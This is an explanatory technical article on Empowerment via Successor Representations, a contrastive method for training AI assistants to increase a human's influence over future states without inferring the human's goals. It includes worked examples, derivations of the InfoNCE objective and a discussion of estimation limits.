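# Contrastive successor-representation estimators of a human's influence over future states

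## Measuring a human's influence instead of inferring a goal

Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR) is a method for training an artificial assistant to help a person whose goals it does not know. It comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Myers, Ellis and colleagues. ESR rewards the assistant according to how much the person's choice of actions affects the future, which trains the assistant to increase that influence. It does this without estimating the person's goal, whereas the more usual approach is to estimate the goal by watching the person and then help achieve it.

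The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing an action in a given situation) to collect more reward over time. The "human" in this work is often simulated, and in the ESR experiments it always is.

### The assistance problem

An assistant and a human act in the same environment. At each step, both observe the current state, such as the position of every object and player, and choose an action. The next state depends on both actions. Only the human knows the reward function, which measures how well things are going for them.

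*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalized this as a game, which later authors call an assistance game. The human and the assistant receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human sees. For example, a robot that watches its owner make coffee should learn to get coffee for the owner, not for itself. The assistant starts with a prior belief over the possible values of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two players can act optimally using only the current state and the assistant's belief about θ.

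That belief usually comes from the human's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique for reward inference, finds the reward function that best explains what the human did. This requires a model of how rewards produce behaviour. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which the human picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the total future reward the human can expect after that action, and β sets how reliably the human takes the better option. The choices are random at β = 0 and become closer to optimal as β grows.

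Inferring a person's goal goes wrong when the person does not fit the model. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in a gridworld, a board of squares that a walker crosses one step at a time, with a large reward at the top and a smaller one at the bottom. A walker who looks at most four steps ahead heads for the bottom because only that reward is close enough to see. An assistant that assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that the bottom reward is worth nearly as much as the top one.

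The assistant can also be wrong about what the person could have chosen. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a person picks the product in flashy packaging because they had no real way to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that misses this wrongly infers that they like flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot is so wrong about the options that the person's choice looks like the worst one under their true reward, and the robot's belief moves strongly towards the opposite reward.

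In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested an assistant that could move heavy blocks out of a simulated person's way and kept a list of squares the person might be heading for. When the list was too long or left out the true goal, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of that goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and the pair stayed stuck until the trial timed out.

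People also change their minds, but the 2016 game keeps θ fixed throughout. This is a modelling choice, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version in which the human's private preferences can differ between rounds.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong human model can lead to a very wrong inferred reward. In any problem with continuous actions, however close the assumed model has to be to the real human, there is some human within that distance for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The proof constructs this human adversarially, by changing their behaviour at exactly the actions the assistant observed. They also proved that if behaviour varies smoothly with the reward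 (the technical condition is strong log-concavity), the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model. Their tests with simulated biases and real human demonstrations fit this second result.

Goal inference can also work when there are many possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft, where there were more than 10^400 possible target structures. With the assistant's help, a simulated builder made 158 block placements and removals instead of about 200, and the completed share of the house rose from about 71% to 80%. This required a good model of how people build and a search procedure for planning under uncertainty.

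Reward inference is still viable. The remaining objection is that everything the assistant does depends on an account of how people turn wants into actions, and nobody has an account that is right in general. With ESR, the assistant only needs to observe which actions the human takes, without a theory of why the human takes them.

### Influence as information

ESR replaces the human's reward with a quantity that goes back to Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*. They wanted a general-purpose measure of how good a situation is for an agent, and took a hint from the board game Othello, where strategy improved greatly once players discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. Counting moves is a crude way to measure influence, because several moves may have the same result and a move's result may vary from one occasion to the next. Information theory handles both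 complications.

Its basic quantity is entropy, which measures uncertainty: H(S) = −Σ p(s) ln p(s), where the sum runs over the possible outcomes s. The mutual information between an action A and a later state S is the drop in uncertainty about the state that comes from knowing the action:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; one bit is about 0.693 nats.

Suppose a human at a junction can go left or right. The floor is slippery, so each choice leads to its own room with probability 0.9 and to the other room with probability 0.1. The human then stays in that room. If the human chooses left and right equally often, both rooms are equally likely for an onlooker who does not see the choice, and the entropy is H(S) = ln 2 = 0.693. For an onlooker who sees the choice, the chance of slipping leaves an entropy of H(S | A) = 0.325. The difference, 0.368 nats, is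 how much the choice influences the outcome.

The same number is also an average of logarithms, a form that matters for learning it from data. Each time the human acts, take the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the room they reached given their choice, divided by its probability when the choice is unknown. If the human goes left and reaches the left-hand room, the result is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588. If they go left but slip into the right-hand room, it is ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609. The first outcome is nine times as common as the second, so the average is 0.368.

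Mutual information depends on how the human happens to behave. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a property of the situation itself, so they defined empowerment as the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could achieve:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

where A can be a sequence of n actions and S is what the agent's sensors register n steps later. Communication engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. It is zero when the agent has no control over what it senses. At the junction no mixture of left and right does better than an even split, so the empowerment there is 0.368 nats whoever is standing in it.

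The maximising choice of actions is used only to measure the human's influence. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) stress in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that empowerment concerns an agent's potential actions, not its actual ones. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) make the same point about assistants in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, where the maximising choice is used to score a state, not to model what the human will do.

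### Future states and effective empowerment

Myers and colleagues changed two things in this definition. The first is the time horizon. Klyubin and colleagues fix a number of steps n and look at the state at the end. ESR draws the number of steps at random from a geometric distribution and calls the state at that point the future state, written s+. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 controls how far ahead the draw tends to fall. With γ = 0.9, and counting from the next step, s+ is the next state with probability 0.1, the one after that with probability 0.09, then 0.081 and so on, for an average of ten steps ahead. Nearer states therefore count for more, but no horizon is out of reach. (At the junction the choice of γ makes no difference, since the human stays in whichever room they enter.)

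The second change is to drop the maximum. Effective empowerment is the mutual information under the policies that the human and the assistant actually follow. At a single state s it is

I(a; s+ | s) = E[ ln ( P(s+ | s, a) / P(s+ | s) ) ]

where a is the human's action and E is the average over the human's choices and what follows from them. The numerator is the chance of reaching s+ after this action, and the denominator is the chance of reaching it averaged over the human's usual mix of actions. At the junction the two measures come apart as soon as the human has a habit:

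| Situation at the junction | Effective empowerment (nats) | Channel capacity (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Human chooses left and right equally often | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Human goes left 95% of the time | about 0.080 | 0.368 |
| A box makes both choices end alike | 0 | 0 |

The second row has the same floor and rooms as the first. The human could steer just as well, but their choice is so predictable that an onlooker learns little from seeing it, and the score drops by almost four fifths. Effective empowerment can never exceed capacity, because capacity is the maximum over a set of behaviours that includes the human's actual one.

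Myers and colleagues give a mostly practical reason for dropping the maximum. During training, an assistant has samples of what this human does, but none of what a more capable human might do in the same situation. They also argue that dropping the maximum directs help towards outcomes the human actually pursues, rather than every physically possible outcome. This second argument assumes that a person's present behaviour is a guide to what is useful to them, though this is a weaker assumption than Boltzmann rationality.

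An assistant should care about more than the present moment, so the full objective adds up effective empowerment along the whole trajectory (the sequence of states the pair passes through), with later steps discounted:

E[ Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s+ | sₜ) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Suppose the human is in a corridor where their actions change nothing, two steps short of the junction, and will choose evenly when they reach it. With γ = 0.9, the sum is zero if the box stays in place and 0.9² × 0.368, or about 0.298, if the assistant moves it in time. Moving the box brings no immediate gain, so an assistant that looked only one step ahead would have no reason to move it.

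### The successor representation

The definition requires the probability of every possible future state, given a state and an action. The idea of describing a state by what tends to follow it predates this work on assistance. In *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, Dayan (1993) proposed that a learning program should treat two states as similar when their successors are similar. Two squares on opposite sides of a wall may be neighbours on the map, but getting from one to the other may take a long detour.

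The simplest successor representation is a table. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) defines the entry for a pair of states s and s′ as the expected number of visits to s′ for an agent that starts in s and follows a given policy, where a visit t steps ahead counts as γᵗ. A variant has a row for each state-action pair. At the junction, with γ = 0.9, the row for "go left" contains 1 for the junction itself (the human is there at the start), 8.1 for the left-hand room and 0.9 for the right-hand one. The row for "go right" has the last two numbers swapped. Leaving out the starting visit and scaling each row to sum to one gives the distribution of s+ for each action, which is 0.9 left and 0.1 right for "go left" and the reverse for "go right". The human's influence depends on how different these rows are, and with the box in place they are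 identical.

A program can fill in such a table from experience without knowing the rules of the environment. After each step, it moves the row for the state it has just left slightly towards a target equal to one visit to that state plus γ times the row for the state it has reached. The finished table can also be used to calculate expected future reward, by multiplying each entry in a row by the reward in the corresponding state and adding up the products. If the left-hand room gives a reward of 1 per step, the expected future reward for going left is 8.1.

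A table needs an entry for every pair of states, which rules it out for camera images or a crowded game screen. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023) relates the table to a method that can handle such inputs. The method maps the present state and action to one learned vector and the future state to another, then uses their inner product in place of the table entry.

### Random rollouts as a stand-in for empowerment

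Before ESR, the main attempt to train assistants on human empowerment was Du and colleagues' Assistance via Empowerment (AvE). The assistant's reward is a weighted estimate of the human's empowerment plus a general term that does not depend on the human's particular goal, such as a penalty for collisions. In one illustration, a robot controls four doors around a person. Opening doors B and C gives the person two new places to go. Opening A adds nothing because the person does not fit through it, and opening D as well as C adds nothing because both lead to the same place.

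The standard procedure for computing exact capacity, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, works on small tables of probabilities but becomes impractical with high-dimensional states or long horizons. Du and colleagues replaced capacity with a measure of spread that could be computed fast enough to use while a person was playing. From the current state, the program simulates random action sequences, called rollouts, and records where each one ends. In their gridworld, it ran 1,000 rollouts and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states, an approach close to earlier work by Salge and colleagues. When positions are continuous, almost every rollout ends somewhere new and a count is uninformative, so they used the variance of the final states instead. For a pendulum, whose true empowerment other methods can compute, the variance correctly peaked at the upright position.

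The spread of end states corresponds only to the first term of I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A), so it can differ from influence. If the junction floor became so slippery that either choice led to either room with probability 0.5, random rollouts would still end half in one room and half in the other. The measured spread would not change, but the human's influence would fall from 0.368 to zero. Du and colleagues acknowledged that their shortcut assumes noise is low and about equal everywhere. Where that holds, the missing second term is much the same in every state and has little effect on comparisons between states.

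The harder problem is that rollouts do not scale to complex environments, an objection that Myers and colleagues raise but say little to explain. In the lunar landing game that Du and colleagues used with real players, the controls allow six actions, so there are about 60 million possible ten-step sequences. The program sampled ten rollouts per state. That can be enough for a lander, whose position changes smoothly with thrust, but not for a kitchen, where a person has to pick up an onion, carry it to a pot and put it in. Random actions almost never string those steps together, so the rollouts would miss most of what the person can do.

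Counting end states also has a ceiling, because a thousand rollouts can reveal at most a thousand distinct outcomes. With enough movable objects, almost every rollout ends in a new arrangement whether the human is free or nearly trapped, so the scores bunch together just below ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Variance has no such ceiling, but on raw images it adds up the change in every pixel, including pixels that the human's actions never affect. Both versions need a simulator that can run forward from any state the assistant might score.

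ESR avoids the rollouts by estimating the ratio P(s+ | s, a) / P(s+ | s) directly from recorded interaction between the human and the assistant. It trains a model with a contrastive loss to distinguish the state that actually came later from states that did not.

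## How contrastive learning produces the estimate

ESR needs the ratio P(s+ | s, a) / P(s+ | s) for states as large as a game screen. Training a model to output each probability directly is hard because the probabilities must sum to one over every possible screen, and there are too many screens to list. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried the direct approach in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, for agents that learn to reach a given goal state. It worked well when the goal state had few dimensions and less well when it had many.

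ESR learns ratios instead of probabilities because ratios do not have to sum to one. It learns two, one that takes the human's action into account and one that leaves it out. Both compare the chance of reaching a future state with how common that state is in the data overall. Subtracting the logarithm of the second from the logarithm of the first gives the logarithm of the ratio that ESR needs.

### Sampling from a recording

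The program records the human and the assistant acting together and stores the trajectories in a replay buffer. To make a training example, it picks a random moment in one trajectory and takes the state s, the assistant's action b and the human's action a. It then draws a number of steps K from the geometric distribution and takes the state K steps later as s+. To find that later state, the program needs whole trajectories stored in order, so Eysenbach and colleagues had to modify a standard replay buffer.

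How K is drawn determines what the final scores measure. Because K is drawn from a geometric distribution, each future state follows a given situation in the training examples about as often as the definition of s+ requires. If the program always took the next state, the same procedure would measure influence over only one step.

Repeating this N times gives a batch of N moments, each paired with the future state that followed it. Nobody has to label anything, because the recording already contains the right answer for each moment. For any one moment, the other N − 1 future states in the batch serve as wrong answers, because they followed other moments.

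### Three networks and a score

Three neural networks turn the examples into vectors (lists of numbers):

- φ(s, b, a) encodes the present state together with both actions.
- φ′(s, b) encodes the present state and the assistant's action, without the human's.
- ψ(s+) encodes the future state.

The score for a moment and a future state is the inner product of their vectors, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. After training, a high score means the future state follows this moment more often than it follows moments in general. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes φ as a sort of latent-space model that predicts the representation of the future from the present, and φ′ as an uncontrolled version of that model.

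A state needs one encoding as a starting point and another as a destination. If one network produced both, the inner product would give the same score for going from A to B as for going from B to A. *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a mountain, which is harder to climb than to slide down.

The inner product also saves a lot of computation. A batch of N moments and N future states has N² pairings, but the program only has to encode each moment and each future state once. With the batch size of 256 that Eysenbach and colleagues used, 512 encodings give 65,536 scores.

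### The symmetrised InfoNCE loss

Write xᵢ for the vector of the i-th moment in the batch, which comes from φ or φ′, and yᵢ for the vector of the future state that followed it. The objective in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* is

L(x, y) = Σᵢ [ ln( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ) ) + ln( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·yᵢ) ) ]

where i and j both run from 1 to N. Training makes L as large as possible. (Strictly speaking, the loss is −L.)

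Both terms turn scores into probabilities and take the logarithm of the right answer's probability. In the first term, the moment is fixed and the candidates are the N future states in the batch. The numerator contains the score of the true future state and the denominator sums over all N candidates, so the fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true state. This probability approaches 1, and its logarithm approaches 0, as the true state's score rises further above the others.

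The second term reverses the test. The future state is fixed, and the model has to pick out which of the N moments that state followed. The loss is called "symmetrised" because it includes this second term, which the plain InfoNCE loss lacks.

A model that gives every pair the same score assigns each candidate a probability of 1/N, so each term equals −ln N, or −5.545 for a batch of 256. Training starts near this value and improves on it as the model learns features of the present that help predict the future.

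ESR applies the objective twice and adds the results:

maximise L(φ, ψ) + L(φ′, ψ)

In the first part, the model can use the human's action to match moments to future states, while in the second it uses φ′, which does not include that action. If the action has no effect on what happens later, both parts can match equally accurately. The more the action affects later states, the less accurate the matches from φ′ are compared with those from the first part.

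### What the scores converge to

The probabilities in the loss are correct only if the scores have a particular form, which a short derivation gives. In the first term, each moment x has N candidate future states. One comes from P(y | x), the distribution of future states after x, and the other N − 1 come from P(y), the distribution of future states across all the data.

Suppose candidate j is the true one. The probability of seeing this particular set of candidates is then P(yⱼ | x) multiplied by P(yₖ) for every other candidate k. Dividing by the product of all N values of P(yₖ), which is the same whichever candidate is the true one, leaves only P(yⱼ | x)/P(yⱼ). Each candidate was equally likely to be the true one at the outset, so

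P(candidate j is the true one) = r(x, yⱼ) / Σₖ r(x, yₖ), where r(x, y) = P(y | x) / P(y)

An average log probability is highest when the model's probabilities equal the real ones. The model's probability for candidate j is its exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all the candidates. The real probability has the same form, with r(x, y) in place of exp(score), so the two are equal if exp(score) equals r(x, y).

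They also agree if exp(score) equals r(x, y)/c(x), where c(x) is any positive function of the moment. All the candidates in the first term share the same moment, so c(x) appears in the numerator and every part of the denominator and cancels. The first term alone therefore leaves the scores partly undetermined.

The second term removes most of this freedom. By Bayes' rule, P(x | y)/P(x) is the same number as P(y | x)/P(y), so running the test backwards leads to the same ratio r(x, y). This time the candidates share the future state, so exp(score) may equal r(x, y)/d(y), where d can depend on the future state but not on the moment. When both terms are at their best, c(x) = d(y) for every moment and every future state. Changing the moment cannot change d(y), and changing the future state cannot change c(x), so both must equal a single constant. (The argument needs data in which different moments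 can lead to some of the same future states. If the recordings came from two buildings with no connection between them, each building could have its own constant.)

*Learning Temporal Distances* gives this form, with its one free constant, as the optimum for large batches. For the two parts of the ESR objective it becomes:

φ(s, b, a)·ψ(s+) = ln [ P(s+ | s, b, a) / P(s+) ] − ln C₁

φ′(s, b)·ψ(s+) = ln [ P(s+ | s, b) / P(s+) ] − ln C₂

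Each of the two losses has its own constant, and the objective doesn't force the constants to be equal. Real networks trained on a limited number of recordings only approximate these values.

At the junction, the human reaches the room they chose with probability 0.9 and chooses each room half the time. Suppose the left-hand room makes up 20% of all future states in the data, the right-hand room makes up another 20%, and corridors and other places make up the rest. With both constants equal to 1, the scores for the left-hand room after the human goes left are:

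- with the human's action: ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.504
- without it: ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.916

Both are positive because standing at the junction already makes the left-hand room more likely than it is across the whole data set. The first is higher because going left makes that room even more likely.

These scores also give the right probabilities in the loss. Take a batch of two moments at the junction: in one the human went left and reached the left-hand room, and in the other they went right and reached the right-hand room. The scores from φ are:

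| | Left-hand room | Right-hand room |
|---|---|---|
| Human went left | 1.504 | −0.693 |
| Human went right | −0.693 | 1.504 |

In the first row, exp(1.504) is 4.5 and exp(−0.693) is 0.5, so the model correctly gives the left-hand room a probability of 4.5/5, or 0.9. The first column also gives 0.9, so both terms of the loss equal ln 0.9, or −0.105. φ′ does not take the human's action as an input, so all four of its scores are 0.916, which gives a probability of 0.5 and a term of −0.693.

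### Subtracting the scores

The share of a room in the data has nothing to do with the human's influence at the junction. It depends on how long the recordings are, where they start and what else the human does. Subtracting one score from the other removes it:

φ(s, b, a)·ψ(s+) − φ′(s, b)·ψ(s+)
= ln P(s+ | s, b, a) − ln P(s+) − ln C₁ − ln P(s+ | s, b) + ln P(s+) + ln C₂
= ln [ P(s+ | s, b, a) / P(s+ | s, b) ] + ln (C₂/C₁)

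For the left-hand room after the human goes left, the difference is 1.504 − 0.916 = 0.588, which equals ln(0.9/0.5). If the left-hand room made up 40% of the data instead of 20%, the two scores would be 0.811 and 0.223, and the difference would still be 0.588.

Subtracting the scores only works if P(s+) is the same in both, so φ and φ′ have to learn from the same pool of future states. They also share the network ψ, so the difference between the scores is (φ − φ′)·ψ. The vector φ − φ′ represents what the human's action adds to a prediction of the future.

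Each difference describes one outcome, and averaging them over the outcomes of the human's choices gives the 0.368 nats found earlier for the junction. The average must use future states that actually followed the action, because with random future states from the buffer it would be a different quantity and could be negative.

The average is the mutual information between the human's action and the future state, conditional on the state and on the assistant's action at that moment. Effective empowerment, as defined earlier, is conditional on the state alone. The derivation in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* treats the two quantities as the same by dropping the assistant's action from its second line onwards, but they can differ. Suppose the human and the assistant each set a switch at random, and a lamp lights up and stays lit if exactly one switch is on. The lamp is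 equally likely to be on or off whichever way the human's switch is set, so the human's influence is zero when the assistant's switch is unknown. If the assistant's switch is known, the human's switch determines whether the lamp lights, and the influence is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The ESR networks would learn this second value.

If the human and the assistant choose independently in each state, the version that includes the assistant's action is at least as large as the version that omits it. The two are equal if the assistant always takes the same action in a given state, so the gap matters most while the assistant is still trying random actions. The definition does not require the assistant's action as an input, but including it made learning easier in the gridworld.

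### The leftover constants

The term ln(C₂/C₁) shifts every estimate by the same amount. If C₁ were 1 and C₂ were 1.5, the shift would be 0.405 nats. The open junction would then score 0.773 instead of 0.368, and the junction with a box in place, where the human has no influence, would score 0.405. A positive estimate therefore does not prove that the human has any influence. The difference between the two scores is still 0.368, which is all an assistant needs to choose between the two situations.

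*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* states that the constants do not affect the solution of the maximisation problem. This is true if every episode has the same length, because the constants then shift the total reward by the same amount whatever the assistant does. It would not be true if the assistant could affect when an episode ends, because a positive shift would then give it a small reward for every extra step, and so a reason to prolong the episode.

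The constants can also be measured, because for any one moment the average of r(x, y) over future states drawn from the whole data set is 1, so the average of exp(score) is 1/C. At the junction, after the human goes left, the average is 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 1, as it should be when C₁ is 1. ESR does not need this correction to train an assistant, but reporting influence in nats does require it.

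If the loss had only the first term, the leftover would be a function c(x) that can differ between situations, so estimates for different situations would no longer be comparable. For instance, training might add 0.5 to every φ score at the blocked junction and nothing at the open one. The blocked junction would then score 0.5 and the open one 0.368, and the assistant would learn to leave the box where it is.

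Eysenbach and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem with the one-directional loss. Their agent compares the actions available in a single state and takes the one with the highest score for its goal, so the leftover term causes errors only if it varies between actions. They added a small penalty to keep that term nearly constant. ESR also compares states, so it needs the stronger guarantee that the symmetrised loss gives.

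The main method in Eysenbach and colleagues avoids the problem in another way, by estimating separately for each pair whether it is real or mismatched. With equal numbers of both, the correct probability that a pair is real is P(y | x) / (P(y | x) + P(y)). The model turns a score f into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−f)), and the result is correct only when f = ln[P(y | x)/P(y)], with no constant left over. Some newer work on goal-reaching agents, such as *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), also uses this binary loss. C₁ and C₂ therefore come from the loss that ESR uses, and other contrastive methods need not have them.

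*Learning Temporal Distances* has the same constant but removes it by subtraction. To measure how far a state is from a goal, it takes the score for starting at the goal and ending there, and subtracts the score for starting at the state and ending at the goal. Both scores come from the same network, so P(goal) and the constant cancel. ESR subtracts one network's score from another's, so ln(C₂/C₁) remains.

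### Why these are successor representations

The scores contain the same information as the successor table. At the junction, the score for going left paired with the left-hand room is 1.504, and exp(1.504) is 4.5. Multiplying by the room's 20% share gives 0.9, the probability that s+ is that room after the human goes left. With γ = 0.9, multiplying by γ/(1 − γ) = 9 gives 8.1, the expected discounted number of visits. This is the left-hand room's entry in the "go left" row of the successor table, a row that the networks store in compressed form.

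*Three Steps at a Time* calls this quantity the successor measure and credits it to Dayan's 1993 work. It is also a value function in the usual reinforcement learning sense. If an agent receives a reward only in one goal state, its expected future reward is proportional to the probability that s+ is that state. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that exp(score) equals this value divided by P(goal), and used the result to train agents to reach goals. ESR uses the same kind of score for a different purpose and does not require a specified goal.

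Each update to the table uses the table's current estimate for the next state, a technique known as bootstrapping, so an error in one row can spread to others. The networks' contrastive loss instead uses only future states that occurred in the recordings. *PRTS* (2026) cites avoiding bootstrapping errors as a reason for using contrastive estimates.

Without bootstrapping, the estimator may fail to combine information from separate recordings. Suppose one recording shows the human unlocking a door, and another shows them walking through the open door into a garden. A table learned by bootstrapping can combine the two to show that unlocking the door makes the garden reachable. The contrastive loss never pairs the unlocking with the garden, because no single recording contains both, so the score may stay low unless the networks happen to generalise. Myers and colleagues addressed this by requiring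 that the learned distance between two states never exceed the distance by way of a third. In a two-dimensional navigation task designed to test for the problem, their agent reached about 80% of its goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. The earlier methods included one that used the contrastive features without the constraint.

ESR has no such constraint, but it keeps collecting new trajectories during training, so a combination missing from the early recordings can appear later. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) describes another way to learn these representations. In environments with finitely many states, its method approximates the successor representation without contrastive examples or bootstrapping.

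### Why no dynamics model or human model is needed

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and the actions. AvE relies on a simulator for this, whereas ESR only scores states that are already in the recordings. In a kitchen, for example, ESR has to pick out the state that occurred twenty steps later from a set of other states, without having to predict what the kitchen will look like. Features such as the number of onions in a pot may be enough for that.

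The human's behaviour comes in through the denominator, P(s+ | s, b), which is an average over the human's possible actions:

P(s+ | s, b) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s+ | s, b, a)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the human chooses action a in state s. Calculating this sum would require a model of the human's policy. ESR trains φ′ on the recordings instead. The human's actions occur there in their usual proportions, so φ′ learns the average without any estimate of π.

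For the human who goes left 95% of the time, the average is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. If the left-hand room still makes up 20% of the data, the φ′ score for it rises from 0.916 to ln(0.86/0.2) = 1.459. The φ score after going left is still 1.504, so the difference falls from 0.588 to 0.045. Nobody had to tell the program about the habit or say whether it comes from a strong preference for the left-hand room or from not having noticed the right-hand one.

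In this sense ESR works without a human model. Its networks still encode a lot about how the human behaves, because φ′ averages over the human's habits and both networks depend on what the human tends to do after the current step. ESR also has to observe the human's actions, which *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* lists as one of the main limitations, since a real person's actions can be hard to observe.

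### Network architectures

The networks in the ESR experiments are small. Both environments are grids, so the networks begin with convolutional layers, which detect the same local patterns across the grid. Fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, then combine the convolutional layers' outputs.

| Environment | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers | Activation function |
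|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle gridworld | 2 | 2 | SiLU |
| Overcooked | 3 | 4 | Leaky ReLU |

The Overcooked design adapts a policy network from earlier work. In the gridworld, the vectors have 100 entries. For one illustration, Myers, Ellis and colleagues used three instead so they could plot the vectors.

A convolutional network takes a stack of grids, called channels, as input, so the actions must also be encoded as channels. ESR uses a one-hot encoding, in which each possible action has its own channel, filled with ones if the player took that action and zeros if not. If a player has six possible actions and takes the fifth, ESR adds six channels to the state and fills only the fifth with ones. If both players have six actions, φ receives twelve extra channels and φ′ receives six.

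The length of the vectors also matters. Many contrastive methods for images scale every vector to length 1, which limits the inner product of any two vectors to at most 1. The correct score for the left-hand room after going left is 1.504, so a network with that restriction could not represent it without an extra scaling factor. Eysenbach and colleagues tried both normalising the vectors and learning a scaling factor for their goal-reaching agents, but each made performance worse, and they used neither.

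## How accurate the estimates are

With ideal networks, the difference between ESR's two scores equals the influence of the human's action, apart from a constant. Real networks fall short of this. There are theoretical limits on what InfoNCE can measure, and one group has compared the paired-score design with probabilities obtained by counting in small text games.

### The ceiling on InfoNCE

InfoNCE also gives an estimate of mutual information directly from the loss. The estimate is the average log probability that the model assigns to the true future state, plus ln N, where N is the number of candidates. A model that assigns every candidate equal probability gets −ln N + ln N = 0, which is the correct value if the present carries no information about the future.

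In *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) proved that, on average, this estimate never exceeds the true mutual information. It also can't exceed ln N, where N is the number of candidates, because the logarithm of a probability is at most 0. With 256 candidates, the limit is 5.545 nats, or 8 bits. Identifying one candidate out of 256 takes 8 bits, so the test can't measure any information the moment provides beyond that.

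The estimate falls short well before it reaches the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, derived a tighter limit. In nats, if the true mutual information is I, the estimate can be at most

I − ln( 1 + (exp(I) − 1)/N )

If the true value is 2 bits and there are four candidates, the estimate can't exceed 1.19 bits, even though the simple ceiling is also 2 bits. With 64 candidates, the estimate can't exceed 1.93 bits.

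The human's influence at the junction is 0.368 nats, far below the ceiling for a batch of 256. But neither of ESR's two losses measures that influence on its own. Each measures how much the present reveals about the future, one with the human's action included and the other without it, and in a large environment this can be a lot. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) warns that for inputs such as natural images, the true value is likely to exceed the ceiling.

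Suppose a building contains 1,000 copies of the junction, each with its own two rooms and all equally common in the recordings. Knowing which junction the human is at gives ln 1,000 = 6.908 nats of information about where they will end up, and knowing their choice as well gives 7.276 nats in total. With a batch of 256, an InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed ln 256 = 5.545 nats, so neither estimate can reach its true value. Even with perfect networks, subtracting one estimate from the other would give an influence of about 0.04 nats instead of 0.368.

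ESR avoids this problem because it subtracts scores, which have no such ceiling. In this building, the correct score for the left-hand room is ln 1,800 = 7.496 after the human goes left and 6.908 without the action. The difference is 0.588, the same as for a single junction.

The batch size still affects how easily the networks learn those scores. About 77% of the time, none of the 255 wrong answers comes from the same junction as the right one, so the networks can identify the right answer from the location alone. They learn what the human's choice does only from the other 23% of cases.

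### Why the difference is not a bound

The true value can't be below a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds can be higher or lower than the true difference. In the building with 1,000 junctions, the true values are 7.276 and 6.908 nats, which differ by 0.368. Estimates of 7.0 and 6.8 differ by only 0.2, while estimates of 7.2 and 6.6 differ by 0.6, even though each estimate is below its true value. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018), McAllester and Stratos similarly point out that guaranteed upper bounds on two entropies give neither an upper nor a lower bound on the difference between them.

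Each average score that ESR subtracts includes an unknown constant, so the averages are not bounds even before the subtraction. Because of leftover terms like this, Ryu and colleagues argue against putting InfoNCE scores directly into the definition of mutual information.

To fix this, Ryu and colleagues add a "none of these" answer, which they call an anchor, and train on some batches where it is correct. Raising every score would now make "none of these" look less likely, so training constrains the overall level of the scores. They tested the method on Gaussian data, images of digits and encoded film reviews, with true values from 2 to 10 bits, and it tracked those values more closely than the other estimators they tried. The anchor didn't improve image classification from the learned vectors, where accuracy was 65.7% with it and 66.0% without. So representations can be good enough for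 another task even if their scores are poor measurements. Errors in the scores matter more for ESR because it uses them directly as a reward.

Another remedy would be to draw the wrong answers only from futures that followed the same state and the same assistant action. The test would then depend entirely on the human's action, and InfoNCE would give a true lower bound on the human's influence. This is practical at a junction that the human passes hundreds of times, but not on a crowded game screen, where the exact same state may never occur twice.

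### EELMA: the same design applied to text

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, adapted the ESR estimator to text, called the method EELMA, and checked it against values they could compute. This account follows the May 2026 version of the paper, for the machine-learning conference ICML. **EELMA measures a language-model agent's influence on its own future observations, not a human's influence.** There is no human to assist and no second player whose actions must be accounted for, so the results are evidence about the estimator and only indirectly about assistance.

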